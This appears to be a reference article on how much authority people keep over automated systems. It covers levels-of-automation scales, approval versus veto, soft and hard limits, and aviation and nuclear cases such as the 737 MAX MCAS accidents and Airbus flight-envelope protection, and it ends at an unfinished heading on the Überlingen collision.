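# Human control and override of low-level choices delegated to machines

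## Low-level choices, delegation and override

When people hand a task to a machine, they also hand over many small choices about how to do it. An autopilot that holds an altitude sets how far the control surfaces move. A warehouse system that keeps the shelves full determines when to reorder a product and how much to order. An AI agent, which uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, picks the next command to run on a computer. Researchers in human factors engineering, the study of how people work with technical systems, have long asked how many of these choices people should keep, approve or be able to reverse. Courts, hospitals and software developers now face the same question.

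Much of the vocabulary comes from research on remote-controlled vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed how a person and a computer could share control of an undersea vehicle, and especially of its mechanical arms. Such research gave engineers the idea of supervisory control, in which a person sets a machine's goals and limits, watches it work and intervenes when needed.

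### Goal, plan and action

A low-level choice is a choice about how to carry out a task whose goal a person has already set. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, works through the example of parking a car. In a conventional car, the driver judges the situation and corrects the steering, accelerator or brake every 100 to 500 milliseconds. In a car with automatic parking, the driver picks the space and starts the manoeuvre, and the car steers and moves back and forth, whether or not the driver stays in the seat. The driver sets the goal, which is a car parked in that particular space, and delegates the plan and the actions. The plan is a path into the space, such as one sweep backwards and a short pull forwards, and the actions are the individual turns of the wheel and touches of the brake.

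Which choices count as details of execution depends on how the person states the goal. The driver of a self-parking car decides only which space to use, but a driverless car can let its passenger out and find a space by itself, so that choice becomes a detail too. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, gives a similar example with a human assistant. A traveller can say "Get me to LAX on Monday", or can specify the booking site, a non-stop flight, a hire car and a hotel. Miller makes this precise by arranging tasks in a hierarchy. A drone's flight over a target breaks down into taking off, flying to the target, photographing it and so on, and the flight to the target breaks down further into legs between waypoints. An operator can order the whole mission in one command or give the waypoints one at a time.

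On Miller's account, a supervisor who delegates a task hands over responsibility for it, along with some authority to decide how to do it and some resources to do it with. An assistant who can spend $5,000 without asking has more freedom than one who must ask about anything over $100, even if both have the same instructions. The supervisor can keep part of the authority and attach conditions to the rest, but must hand over some of it, because a supervisor who still makes every decision has saved no work.

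A low-level choice can have serious consequences, because "low-level" describes only its place in the hierarchy. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, cites flash crashes in which high-frequency trading algorithms caused billions of dollars in losses within a few minutes. Each order in such a crash is a small detail of a strategy that people chose. Shneiderman adds that market managers can often repair the damage if they have adequate logs of the trades. But a single steering correction by a self-parking car may cause it to hit and kill a child, which nobody can undo.

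### Four functions and ten levels

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A parking system does all four. Its sensors measure the gap, its software works out whether the car will fit and selects a path, and its motors turn the wheel. A reversing camera only gathers information and leaves the other three functions to the driver.

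A designer can automate each function to a different degree. Herrmann describes factory software that monitors the pressure in a pump and warns when the pump is about to fail. Information gathering and analysis are almost entirely automatic, but a plant operator still judges whether the pump might fail and whether replacing it is worth the cost, and a mechanic replaces it. Parasuraman and colleagues recommend that designers judge a division of work between people and machines first by its effect on the people's performance, because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can burden them with new coordination tasks. Designers should then consider the machine's reliability and the consequences of wrong decisions.

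For the amount of say a person keeps, the usual yardstick is a ten-level scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank. In the form in which later authors generally cite it, the levels run as follows:

1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
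6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and must then inform the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts and itself determines whether to inform the person.
10. The computer chooses and acts with no regard to the person.

Inagaki (2018), in *自動化レベル* ("Levels of automation"), writes that engineers in the 1970s used the scale when studying how to control the Apollo lunar lander, and that it is still used in aviation, railways, cars and nuclear plants. He and his colleagues found a gap between levels 6 and 7 and added level 6.5, at which the computer announces what it is about to do and then does it, with no time for a veto.

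### Approval and veto

At level 5, the machine waits for a person's consent before each action. This is step-by-step approval, which aviation researchers call management by consent. At level 6, the machine acts unless a person steps in. This is intervention by exception, or management by exception in the aviation literature. The operator can allow or refuse an action at either level, but the levels differ in what happens when the operator doesn't respond. An operator who looks away for ten seconds holds up good actions under step-by-step approval and lets bad ones through under intervention by exception.

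Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, adapts the scale to weapons and reduces it to five levels, but keeps the distinction between approving an action and vetoing it. At level 3 a program selects a target and a person must approve the attack. At level 4 the person has only a restricted time to veto it. Sharkey's ideal is level 1, at which a person deliberates about the target before starting any attack. Miller makes the same distinction between "Approval" and "Override" authority. He warns that with Override authority the person's intervention may come too late, or may itself make the system unstable, and that a waiting period before the machine acts is only a partial remedy.

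*Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots, who strongly favoured management by consent over management by exception, most often citing control as the reason. They moved towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. Letting an action proceed unless someone objects is reasonable when the task is less critical. It is harder to justify under time pressure or high workload, because a pilot who is too busy to approve an action is probably also too busy to veto it. The survey recorded pilots' stated preferences and does not show which arrangement catches more errors.

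A veto is useful only if the person holding it is following what happens. Barshi distinguishes a person "in the loop", who controls a machine directly, from one "on the loop", who supervises the automation and has to be ready to intervene if it fails. A person is out of the loop when they no longer follow a process closely enough to notice a fault or take over well, which can happen under any arrangement on the scale that leaves them little to do. A related weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In an experiment on the supervision of several uncrewed aircraft, Cummings and Mitchell found signs of it among operators who worked under management by exception.

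### Kinds of override

An override is a person's act of stopping, replacing or reversing a machine's choice. The red emergency button is the most familiar means, but it is a poor model for the others, as Herrmann explains. It shuts everything down, and restarting may be slow and expensive, so people avoid pressing it and instead let a doubtful process run or devise workarounds. He proposes that machines offer a range of temporary interventions, after which the automatic process resumes. He sorts these into six levels by how much planning they require of the user. He based the ordering on a psychological theory of how people plan and monitor their actions and did not test it empirically, but his examples illustrate the range well.

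The simplest intervention is a pause. A driver who sees preschool children approaching can halt an automated parking manoeuvre until they have passed. A warehouse manager can hold back one order until a storm is over.

Taking over requires more of the driver. If she notices that the car is about to roll onto the soil around an unprotected tree, she can steer it into the space herself and leave the automatic system unchanged. When a machine makes separate decisions rather than controlling a continuous movement, the equivalent is correcting a single decision. The manager can change the quantity in one order while the software continues to handle the others.

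A person can also change a rule temporarily. The driver might instruct the parking system to change direction further away from obstacles during this one manoeuvre, and a household might water the garden less for several days. Such a change takes some foresight, because its effects come later and may spread to other processes. It can also serve as an experiment. Herrmann's plant operator, who suspects that the pump warnings come too early, raises the pressure threshold, keeps a spare pump at hand and waits to see whether the old one fails. She can also check whether the higher threshold would have missed earlier breakdowns that the software predicted correctly.

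Lastly, a person can change the rule permanently. Herrmann calls this reconfiguration and distinguishes it from intervention, using his office coffee machine as an example. One employee turns a knob to get more water in one cup. Unless the setting then returns to normal, that employee has made a decision for everybody. Forgotten changes can also be dangerous. Some lorry drivers switch off the automatic brake assistant near motorway slip roads, where cars that merge closely in front can trigger unwanted braking, and then forget to switch it on again. A button that suspended the assistant for a set time would remove that risk. If drivers pressed the button at every slip road, the default would need to change. Herrmann's general rule is that people should not have to make the same correction repeatedly, and that where they do, someone should reconfigure or replace the machine.

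### Soft and hard limits

An attempt to override a machine may fail. Final authority is the power to prevail when the person's and the machine's commands conflict, and designers often assign it by building in limits. A person can force their way past a soft limit, although the machine resists. For example, a lane-keeping system sets a soft limit if it pushes the steering wheel back towards the middle of the lane but a driver can still leave the lane by pulling harder. A person cannot cross a hard limit while the system works normally.

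Shneiderman gives several examples of hard limits, which he calls interlocks. The door of a self-cleaning oven stays locked above 600 degrees Fahrenheit. A breath-test device keeps a drunk driver from starting the car, and Positive Train Control, an American railway safety system, prevents train drivers from taking curves at high speed. Pilots can engage reverse thrust only once a gauge in the landing gear indicates that the aircraft is on the ground. Aircraft manufacturers have built both soft and hard limits into flight controls.

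The condition "while the system works normally" matters in the definition because a false reading from the landing gear gauge would make the interlock block reverse thrust on a runway where the pilots needed it. Anyone who installs a hard limit therefore relies on its sensor, and on having foreseen when a person might have good reason to cross the limit.

### What the scales leave out

Shneiderman objects that the ten levels of automation put human control and automation at opposite ends of one scale, which implies that a designer can increase one only by reducing the other. He puts them on separate axes, so a design can be high on both. He argues that people who use cameras and lifts appreciate the automation and still think of themselves as operating the device, while a surgical robot lets a surgeon make more precise incisions. Airbags and anti-lock brakes combine high automation with low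 human control, because nobody could intervene in time. Cycling and playing the piano combine high human control with low automation, because people want the mastery that comes from doing these things themselves.

This is a fair criticism of using a single label for a whole device, but the trade-off remains. A photographer with an automatic camera has high control over the goal, the picture, but low control over steps such as setting the shutter speed. Miller had already observed that the ten levels describe only authority, not which tasks the machine performs. For a single choice of shutter speed, the camera either waits for the photographer's consent or sets the speed without it.

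Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, argue that the evidence for the scales is weak. To guide design, levels should predict how well people perform, how heavy their workload is and how well they understand the situation. A review of 18 experiments by other researchers had found such patterns, but only four of the 18 used participants other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning took those four and added their own study of licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator. Across the five studies, the rank correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance of the main task was zero in three, strongly negative in one and perfectly positive in another. Five studies are few, and Jamieson and Skraaning have doubts about the ranking method, which they borrowed from the review. They also grant that levels may predict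 performance in simple work, but the scales lack support in the complex workplaces where designers would most like guidance.

Some practitioners have also found levels of automation unhelpful. Several airlines wrote explicit levels into their policies and later dropped them, because pilots combine autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that do not fit a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody did. Writing from within the US Federal Aviation Administration, Kaliardos (2022) reports in *Enough Fluff* that specialists who approve aircraft designs may examine hundreds of functions one by one and do not use automation categories, because these hide the details they need.

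Defenders of these popular scales make modest claims for them. David Kaber, who has worked on such taxonomies for many years, accepts that the experimental results conflict. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he argues that levels are handy, that they are the best thing human factors researchers have to offer designers, and that the standards body SAE has adopted a version for driving automation, with six levels from fully manual to fully automatic. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019) presents levels as a basis for conceptual design, the early stage at which engineers sketch who will do what. Kaber has also called for better descriptions of how people respond to each level. Kaliardos, despite his criticism, agrees that categories can offer useful perspectives and help to structure research.

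The scales do seem useful when engineers apply them to one choice at a time. Miller's drone operator might insist on approving the take-off, leave the route entirely to the machine and accept no more than a recommendation about the photographs. Giving each task its own level describes that mission well, which a single number could not do, and shows where the operator would have to pay attention.

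### Three positions on the last word

Such a description does not settle which level each choice should have. One position is that people should have final authority over every choice, so that all limits are soft and people can override any action. An opposing position is that the machine should have final authority over some actions, where people are too slow or a mistake would do too much harm, and that hard limits are acceptable there. A third is that people should set the goals and limits, leave the steps to the machine and intervene only in exceptional cases, because controlling each step takes more attention than it is worth.

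## The case for leaving the last word with the person

People who want a human override on every action do not usually object to automation. Billings, a NASA researcher, thought in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991) that automatic systems could already do nearly all the continuous work of flying an airliner, but his first principle was still that the human operator must be in command. To command, pilots need an active part in the operation, though that part may consist of managing machines. They also need a steady flow of information and automation that behaves predictably enough for them to monitor it. Billings wanted machines to monitor people as well, because people make mistakes too.

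The case for letting people override machines rests on three premises. Designers cannot foresee every situation, people may know things that the sensors do not measure, and whoever is held responsible for a result must be able to change it. The first two premises concern results, so evidence could overturn them. The third is a claim about fairness, which someone could hold even if overrides did little to improve safety.

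### Situations nobody designed for

Billings pointed to aircraft that failed in ways nobody had predicted. In 1989 an engine broke up on a United Airlines DC-10 at Sioux City, and a cargo door failed on a United 747. He warned that the digital computers on which a flight depends were also likely to fail "in unpredicted ways at unpredictable times".

David Woods of Ohio State University worked on the same problem in robotics. In 2004 he and his colleagues published a rule, which Shneiderman quotes, named after the roboticist Robin Murphy. They wrote that any robotic system in use will fall short of the autonomy its designers aimed for, and that the people who must deal with the shortfall will lack good ways to coordinate with it. Airline pilots know this from experience. Dave McKenney, a United captain who directed pilot training programmes for the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union,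 told a Flight Safety Foundation audience that the industry has relied on human pilots to step in when an automated system fails.

An unforeseen situation is a reason for an override only if the person would handle it better than the machine. Billings believed people would, because they can reason by analogy from past experience, while computers could do so only in narrow, well-understood domains. He was writing about the computers of 1991, and his comparison is weaker for machines that can reason about unfamiliar problems. His argument is stronger against hard limits, which depend entirely on the designer's foresight.

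### What the sensors miss

Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) argue in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* that automation cannot reliably detect when its picture of the world is wrong, so somebody else has to. For example, mud on a self-driving car's sensors may make a clear road register as full of obstacles. A hospital monitor may sound its alarm constantly for a marathon runner with a naturally low resting heart rate, until someone who knows about the running recognises that the alarm threshold is wrong for this patient.

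Sensors can also detect what people miss. Billings reports that crashes in which pilots flew a sound aircraft into the ground fell sharply after airliners began to carry ground proximity warning systems in 1975. These devices are consistent with his principle because they alert the pilots and leave the manoeuvre to them. A warning is enough only when people have time to act on it, and an airbag has to open too quickly for that.

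### Responsibility and authority

In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker recalls Billings applying the argument from responsibility to air traffic control. Since the human controller will ultimately answer for what happens, Billings said, "you cannot hold someone responsible for something over which they don't have full authority". In his 1991 report, Billings applies the same reasoning to pilots. American regulations give the pilot in command almost unlimited authority so that they can meet an equally broad responsibility for the flight.

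The argument requires authority and responsibility to match, but they would also match if both moved to the manufacturer. The pilot would then bear no blame for what a hard limit did. Billings does not pursue this option because he treats the pilot's ultimate responsibility as an axiom of civil aviation. Where that axiom holds, the pilot should also have final authority. That authority requires more than an off switch. Jalaeian and colleagues add that people need time to monitor a machine and intervene, since otherwise they will answer for actions they could not have controlled.

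### Boeing's soft limits

On the Boeing 777, a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers relay the pilot's commands to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. Software could therefore block a command, but Boeing chose soft limits, which Evans (1999) describes in *Safety in Avionics*. As a pilot approaches a preset threshold, warnings sound and light up and the controls become heavier, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can still go past it. A protected switch also gives the pilot direct control of the aircraft.

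In 1999, airline pilots argued about a limit on how sharply they could pull up. Pulling up increases the load on the wings, which engineers measure in g, or multiples of the aircraft's weight. The airliners had a design load of 2.5 g and a 50% structural safety margin, which suggests that they could withstand about 3.8 g. Airbus set a hard limit at 2.5 g, but a 777 pilot about to hit a mountain could pull 5 g if that seemed necessary.

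A harder pull curves the flight path upwards more tightly. When an aircraft pulls up from level flight, the radius of the curve in metres is roughly v² ÷ 9.8(n − 1), where v is the speed in metres per second and n is the load in g. At 300 knots, or 154 metres per second, the radius is about 1,600 metres at 2.5 g and about 970 metres at 3.5 g. That difference could carry an aircraft over a ridge. The advantage disappears at lower speeds, where the wing stalls, or loses lift, before it can produce the extra force.

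Ron Rogers, an Airbus A320 captain who ran aircraft evaluation for the Air Line Pilots Association, wanted pilots to be able to exceed the Airbus load limit. He granted that a load above 3.8 g might damage the structure, but argued that the structure "is more severely compromised by terrain impact". He proposed a button on the side stick that would raise the limit to 3 g with one press and 3.5 g with a second.

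Supporters of this view cited a China Airlines 747SP that lost power in its outer right engine over the Pacific in 1985. The autopilot compensated until it reached the end of its range and disconnected, and the aircraft rolled over and fell from about 40,000 feet to 9,000 in two minutes. The crew reached 5 g as they recovered from the dive. It tore off large parts of the tail, but the crew landed safely in San Francisco.

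The incident is good evidence that pilots can survive a load far above 2.5 g, but weaker evidence that they need one. John Lauber, who headed Airbus's safety office in Washington, argued that the protections on an Airbus would have kept the aircraft out of such a dive. He also objected to Rogers's button because pilots would have to train with it, nobody had data to base the training on, and the extra half g could turn an approaching stall into a real one.

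### The two 737 MAX accidents

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months after software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing had added the software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to improve handling when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the nose unusually high. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that pilots adjust, or trim, to keep the aircraft balanced. It used the speed, the flap position, the rate at which the nose was rising or falling, and the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. When the measured angle passed a threshold, MCAS trimmed the nose down.

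Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS's nose-down trim with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but MCAS started again five seconds later if the measured angle of attack stayed high. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column also interrupted automatic nose-down trim. Boeing suspended that function while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to be able to trim the nose down while the pilot was pulling it up. The only other override was a pair of cut-out switches behind the thrust levers. Either one cut power to the stabiliser's motor, which stopped MCAS but also disabled the pilots' electric trim, so they had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

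On 28 October 2018 maintenance staff in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a replacement sensor that read 21 degrees too high. On the next flight MCAS activated repeatedly, and the crew stopped it with the cut-out switches and continued to Jakarta. They reported some faults after landing but did not mention using the switches or the stall warning that had shaken the captain's control column throughout the flight.

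A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning, as flight 610. The column began to shake as the nose lifted, and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. The captain asked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which the first officer needed more than a minute to find. Neither pilot identified the problem as a runaway stabiliser, the fault the cut-out switches were meant for. The captain countered MCAS with the trim switches about twenty times in just over five minutes, while air traffic controllers kept giving the crew new headings. He then handed control to the first officer, who corrected much less. At one point MCAS trimmed the nose down for eight seconds and he trimmed it back up for one. Within a minute he was pulling on the column with a force of 93 pounds and the aircraft was falling at more than 10,000 feet a minute. All 189 people on board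 died.

The aircraft's manual and the pilots' training contained nothing about MCAS. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives lists as a contributing factor that Boeing had not correctly enabled an alert that warns when the two sensors disagree. The alert would also have helped the mechanics find the faulty sensor before the last flight.

After the accident, regulators ordered airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions for dealing with unwanted trim. The regulators did not require formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. On 10 March 2019 a false angle-of-attack reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* reports that the pilots countered only part of the nose-down trim and used the cut-out switches after MCAS had activated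 twice.

Data published by the Aviation Safety Network show that the cut-out worked, because the stabiliser did not move when MCAS activated a third time. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and the nose rose only when both pilots pulled together, with forces of 80 to 110 pounds. The captain asked the first officer to try the hand wheel, but it was too heavy to turn. The flight data indicate that electric trim was working again shortly before the end of the flight, and MCAS then pushed the nose down once more. The aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

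Investigators disagreed about whether the crew could have recovered. The Ethiopian authorities attributed the crash to MCAS and a single faulty sensor, which they said had put the aircraft into an "unrecoverable" dive, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). The US National Transportation Safety Board replied that the existing procedures would have allowed a recovery. It argued that if the pilots had fully countered MCAS with the electric trim switches, the forces on the column would have stayed manageable even after they cut power to the electric trim (AIN, 2022). The French air accident investigation bureau accepted the Ethiopian account of MCAS's role but wanted a fuller analysis of the crew's performance (BEA, 2023). Even on the American account, the override worked well only if the pilots trimmed the aircraft before cutting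 the power.

### An override that pilots can use

The 737 MAX had an override, which the crew from Denpasar had used successfully, so Jalaeian and colleagues are not quite accurate in citing it as a case of automation that did not defer to people. The accidents are better evidence that a person needs more than a working switch. The pilot has to realise that a machine is causing the trouble, connect the symptoms with the right control and use it before the forces become too great. The Lion Air captain tried to do this while dealing with a shaking column, conflicting instruments and a radio. Shneiderman blames excessive automation, and adds that the designers left MCAS out of the manual because they believed it could not fail.

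Some overrides are easier for pilots to remember. Evans describes a button on the control yoke of the Embraer EMB-145, a regional jet, that disables the autopilot, the elevator trim and the device that pushes the nose down before a stall. A pilot of the Douglas MD-90 gets emergency thrust by pushing the throttles forward through a bar. The soft limits on the 777 require even less memory, since the pilot overrides them by pulling harder on controls that he or she is already pulling. Lauber's worry about training applies much more to a special button, which a pilot might need once in a career, than to a soft limit.

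Boeing's repair of MCAS also gave pilots the last word. Boeing announced that the revised version turns on only if both sensors agree and activates only once in response to a false reading. Pilots can now always overcome it by pulling back on the control column, the obvious response to a falling nose.

### When people override a safeguard that works

An override that people can easily find and use also lets them stop a machine from doing the right thing. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The pressure fell, and emergency pumps started automatically to replace the water. Within minutes the operators cut the flow back sharply, because the water level was high in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the system's pressure, and they had been trained not to overfill the system. About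 half of the reactor core melted. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that it would have remained a minor incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. A hard limit on reducing the flow would probably have saved the reactor.

Billings's principles suggest that these operators were not in command in his sense, because they lacked the information they needed. A light on the control panel had gone out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. A display of the valve's actual position might have led them to keep the pumps running. That explains their mistake, but the objection remains, because people with final authority will sometimes act on bad information. Here the automatic system was responding to the falling pressure, which was a better guide than the water level.

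A defender of overrides could also propose a soft limit. Billings wanted machines to monitor people, and a control system that did so might have warned the operators that low pressure and a high water level together could mean a leak. It could then have required a second, deliberate action before reducing the flow. That might have made them reconsider. But more than a hundred alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators were confident they understood the problem, so they might well have overridden the limit.

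Shneiderman accepts part of the objection. He warns against excessive human control as well as excessive automation, and recommends interlocks where a human error could be deadly. He therefore accepts some limits that people cannot override. Anyone who rejects even those limits has to argue that a safeguard could act on a false reading. A safeguard that nobody could switch off would have kept the water flowing at Three Mile Island, but on the flight from Denpasar the sensor was wrong, and the crew landed safely because they could cut the power.

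## The case for giving the machine the last word on some actions

Supporters of machine authority usually want it for particular actions, not for a whole flight or drive. Their case applies where a person has too little time to judge a situation, or judges it worse than the machine does. A lack of time justifies letting the machine act without prior approval, but people could still be free to reverse what it does. To justify denying them an override, supporters must also argue that people would too often use it wrongly, as the operators at Three Mile Island did when they cut the emergency cooling.

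### Seconds to respond

Inagaki (2005) points out in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* that the time available after a warning varies greatly. An enhanced ground proximity system gives its most urgent warning 20 to 30 seconds before an aircraft would hit the terrain. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tells pilots to climb or descend 15 to 35 seconds before another aircraft would be nearest, and pilots have about five seconds to respond. A collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds before the crash. Pilots can reasonably keep the decision in the first two cases, but a driver who spends two seconds wondering about the warning may have no time left to brake.

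Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, quotes William Rouse's 1988 argument that people need a machine's help most when they are overloaded, which is also when they have the least attention to spare for requesting it. Someone with enough attention to instruct and monitor the machine, Rouse argued, could probably do the task unaided. The laboratory evidence that Inagaki reviews is mixed. In one experiment, people managed resources more efficiently if they chose when to hand over another task. Other experiments suggested that leaving the choice to people worked less well when workload rose abruptly, and that tired participants often failed to switch the automation on when they should have.

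A ground collision avoidance system for combat aircraft gives the pilot the first chance to act. It warns the pilot to pull up and does nothing more if the pilot responds aggressively. If the pilot doesn't respond, the computer takes control and flies the manoeuvre.

People can also respond promptly and still leave out a step. In 1995 the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, began to climb as soon as they heard a terrain warning, but forgot that they had extended the speed brakes, panels that create drag. The aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki thinks that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash, and that it would be safe because a pilot would hardly ever want full thrust and speed brakes together. Such a device would help the pilots do what they were already trying to do, so it is much easier to defend than one that blocks their commands.

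### Rejecting a take-off

Inagaki's best-known analysis concerns an engine failure on the runway. Before take-off, the crew uses the aircraft's weight, the runway length and other conditions to calculate a decision speed, V1. A pilot who intends to stop must begin slowing the aircraft by the time it reaches V1. If an engine fails below that speed, the standard rule is to reject the take-off. Once the aircraft has reached V1, the rule is to continue, climb on the remaining power and return for an emergency landing.

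The rule is simple, but according to Inagaki the pilot has only one or two seconds to apply it. In that time the pilot has to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether it justifies stopping and pull back the throttles. At 150 knots, an aircraft covers about 150 metres in two seconds.

In Inagaki's model, the sensor can give a false alert and the pilot can misread the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike may feel like an engine failure. The pilot may also hesitate, unable to tell whether the alert is right. Wrong and late decisions both cause losses, which depend on the circumstances. Inagaki compares the expected loss after an alert if the pilot decides with that if the computer decides. The expected loss is the sum of the losses from all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

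A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the aircraft's speed matters. Suppose that 10 of every 100 alerts are false and that the computer rejects the take-off after every alert. The pilot recognises all the false alerts but hesitates too long after 5 of every 100 alerts. Well below V1, plenty of runway is left, so an unnecessary stop and a late decision might each do 1 unit of harm. The expected harm over 100 alerts is then 10 units under the computer and 5 under the pilot. Just below V1, an unnecessary stop might do 4 units of harm, and a late decision might do 100 because it could send the aircraft off the end of the runway. The expected harm rises to 40 units under the computer and 500 under the pilot.

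Inagaki proves that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has failed. Between those speeds, the better choice depends on the situation. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) summarise the more general principle that a task should go to automation when a person cannot respond effectively in the time available.

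Inagaki reports that improving the cockpit display did not make decisions as accurate as transferring authority between pilot and computer did. A defender of human authority could reply that better displays would remove the hesitation. An "Engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, found experimentally that a display reading "Go" or "Abort" worked better. Aircraft designers already keep some information from pilots after V1. For example, a fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet or 25 seconds have passed.

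Pilots may also decide correctly and then move the wrong control. *Explaining the Unexplainable ‘Action Slips’* (Lau, 2026) discusses such a slip by a Boeing 777 first officer in June 2024. The airline encouraged its pilots to select controls deliberately, but the investigators concluded that preventing these slips remained a challenge. Pausing to confirm a movement is good advice for most of a flight, but near V1 the pilot does not have time to pause.

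The model shows that authority should pass from the pilot to the computer at some speed, which depends on how often alerts are false and how often pilots hesitate. If the sensor were poor enough, the pilot should decide all the way to V1. Inagaki also grants that a computer with authority can fail, so pilots may have to watch it closely on top of their other work.

### Blocking a driver

An engine failure requires a quick decision from someone who may hesitate. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, analyse a different problem, in which a person has already decided to do something dangerous. Their example is a driver who starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. The computer could sound a warning, stiffen the steering wheel (a soft limit) or briefly ignore the driver's steering (a hard limit).

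A hard limit prevents the accident only if the computer detects the lane change and recognises the danger. If these functions fail independently, the probability of prevention is the product of their probabilities of success. With a warning or a soft limit, the driver must also give up the manoeuvre, which adds a third probability to the product. A hard limit therefore prevents at least as many accidents as the alternatives. All three make mistaken interventions equally often, but a driver can ignore a mistaken warning or steer harder against a mistaken soft limit, while a mistaken hard limit prevents a safe lane change.

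Suppose, again with invented numbers, that drivers begin a million lane changes, of which 1,000 are dangerous. The computer objects to 90% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the safe ones, and 70% of drivers give way when the wheel stiffens. A hard limit then stops 900 dangerous lane changes and a soft limit stops 630. But the hard limit also blocks 9,990 safe ones, which drivers could have completed against a soft limit. The hard limit is the better design only if a dangerous lane change is on average more than 37 times as bad as a blocked safe one. It probably is if a blocked driver just stays behind a lorry for a while. It might not be if some of the blocked drivers were swerving to avoid a child.

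In driving simulator experiments by Inagaki and two colleagues, warnings prevented fewer accidents than automatic action because some drivers disregarded them. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but were reluctant to let the machine block a lane change, even though the simulated computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people more easily accept a machine that does what they failed to do than one that stops them from doing what they want. They propose soft limits as one solution, although a hard limit would prevent more accidents.

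### Airbus's hard limits

Airbus chose hard limits for its fly-by-wire airliners, beginning with the A320 in 1988. Airbus says the flight computers limit the angle of attack to prevent a stall, and limit speed because flying too fast can damage the aircraft or make it hard to control. They also restrict how steeply the nose can point up or down and how far and how fast the aircraft can roll, and they cap the load on the structure at 2.5 g, the limit Ron Rogers wanted pilots to be able to exceed. If the aircraft is flying too slowly, the engines can increase thrust automatically.

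When a pilot pulls the side stick fully back, the nose rises until the aircraft reaches one of these limits, usually the load limit at high speed or the angle-of-attack limit at low speed, and the computers hold it there even if the pilot keeps pulling. Inagaki (2002), in *Challenge toward ultimate safety*, explains that pilots can make a large movement to escape danger without causing a stall, and can give their full attention to the danger. With Boeing's soft limits, a pilot still has to judge how hard to pull. Airbus compares its protections to anti-lock brakes, which let a driver press the pedal as hard as possible without worrying about locking the wheels.

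The limits apply while the flight controls are in what Airbus calls "normal law". They remain after any single failure, but certain combinations of failures can remove some or all of them. In "alternate law", the pilot has to avoid exceeding the aircraft's limits. Pilots who have come to rely on the protection may therefore lose it when they are already dealing with several faults. Since 2020 Airbus has upgraded its aircraft so that more protections and alerts remain available in alternate law.

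### What the accident rates show

These protections should prevent loss-of-control accidents, in which pilots fail to bring an aircraft back within its safe limits in time. Airbus reports that such accidents have fallen by 89% on the latest generation of airliners with such protection. Airbus' *Accident Rates* gives a newer figure, a 91% lower rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents than in the previous generation. By the end of 2025, the latest generation had made more than 293 million flights and had gone ten years without a fatal accident of this type.

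These figures compare whole generations of aircraft, which differ in many ways besides their limits. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* credits the long decline in accidents to new technologies in each generation and continuous smaller improvements. Conditions have changed for older aircraft too. The International Air Transport Association recorded no loss-of-control accidents anywhere in the industry in 2025, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*.

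The figures are even less informative about whether pilots should have an override. Airbus counts the Boeing 777 and 787 among the aircraft with modern flight envelope protection, and the 777's limits are soft. Even if protection caused the entire improvement, that would not show that hard limits work better than soft ones. The last ten years don't settle the matter either, because neither design had a fatal loss-of-control accident in that time.

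### The Überlingen collision

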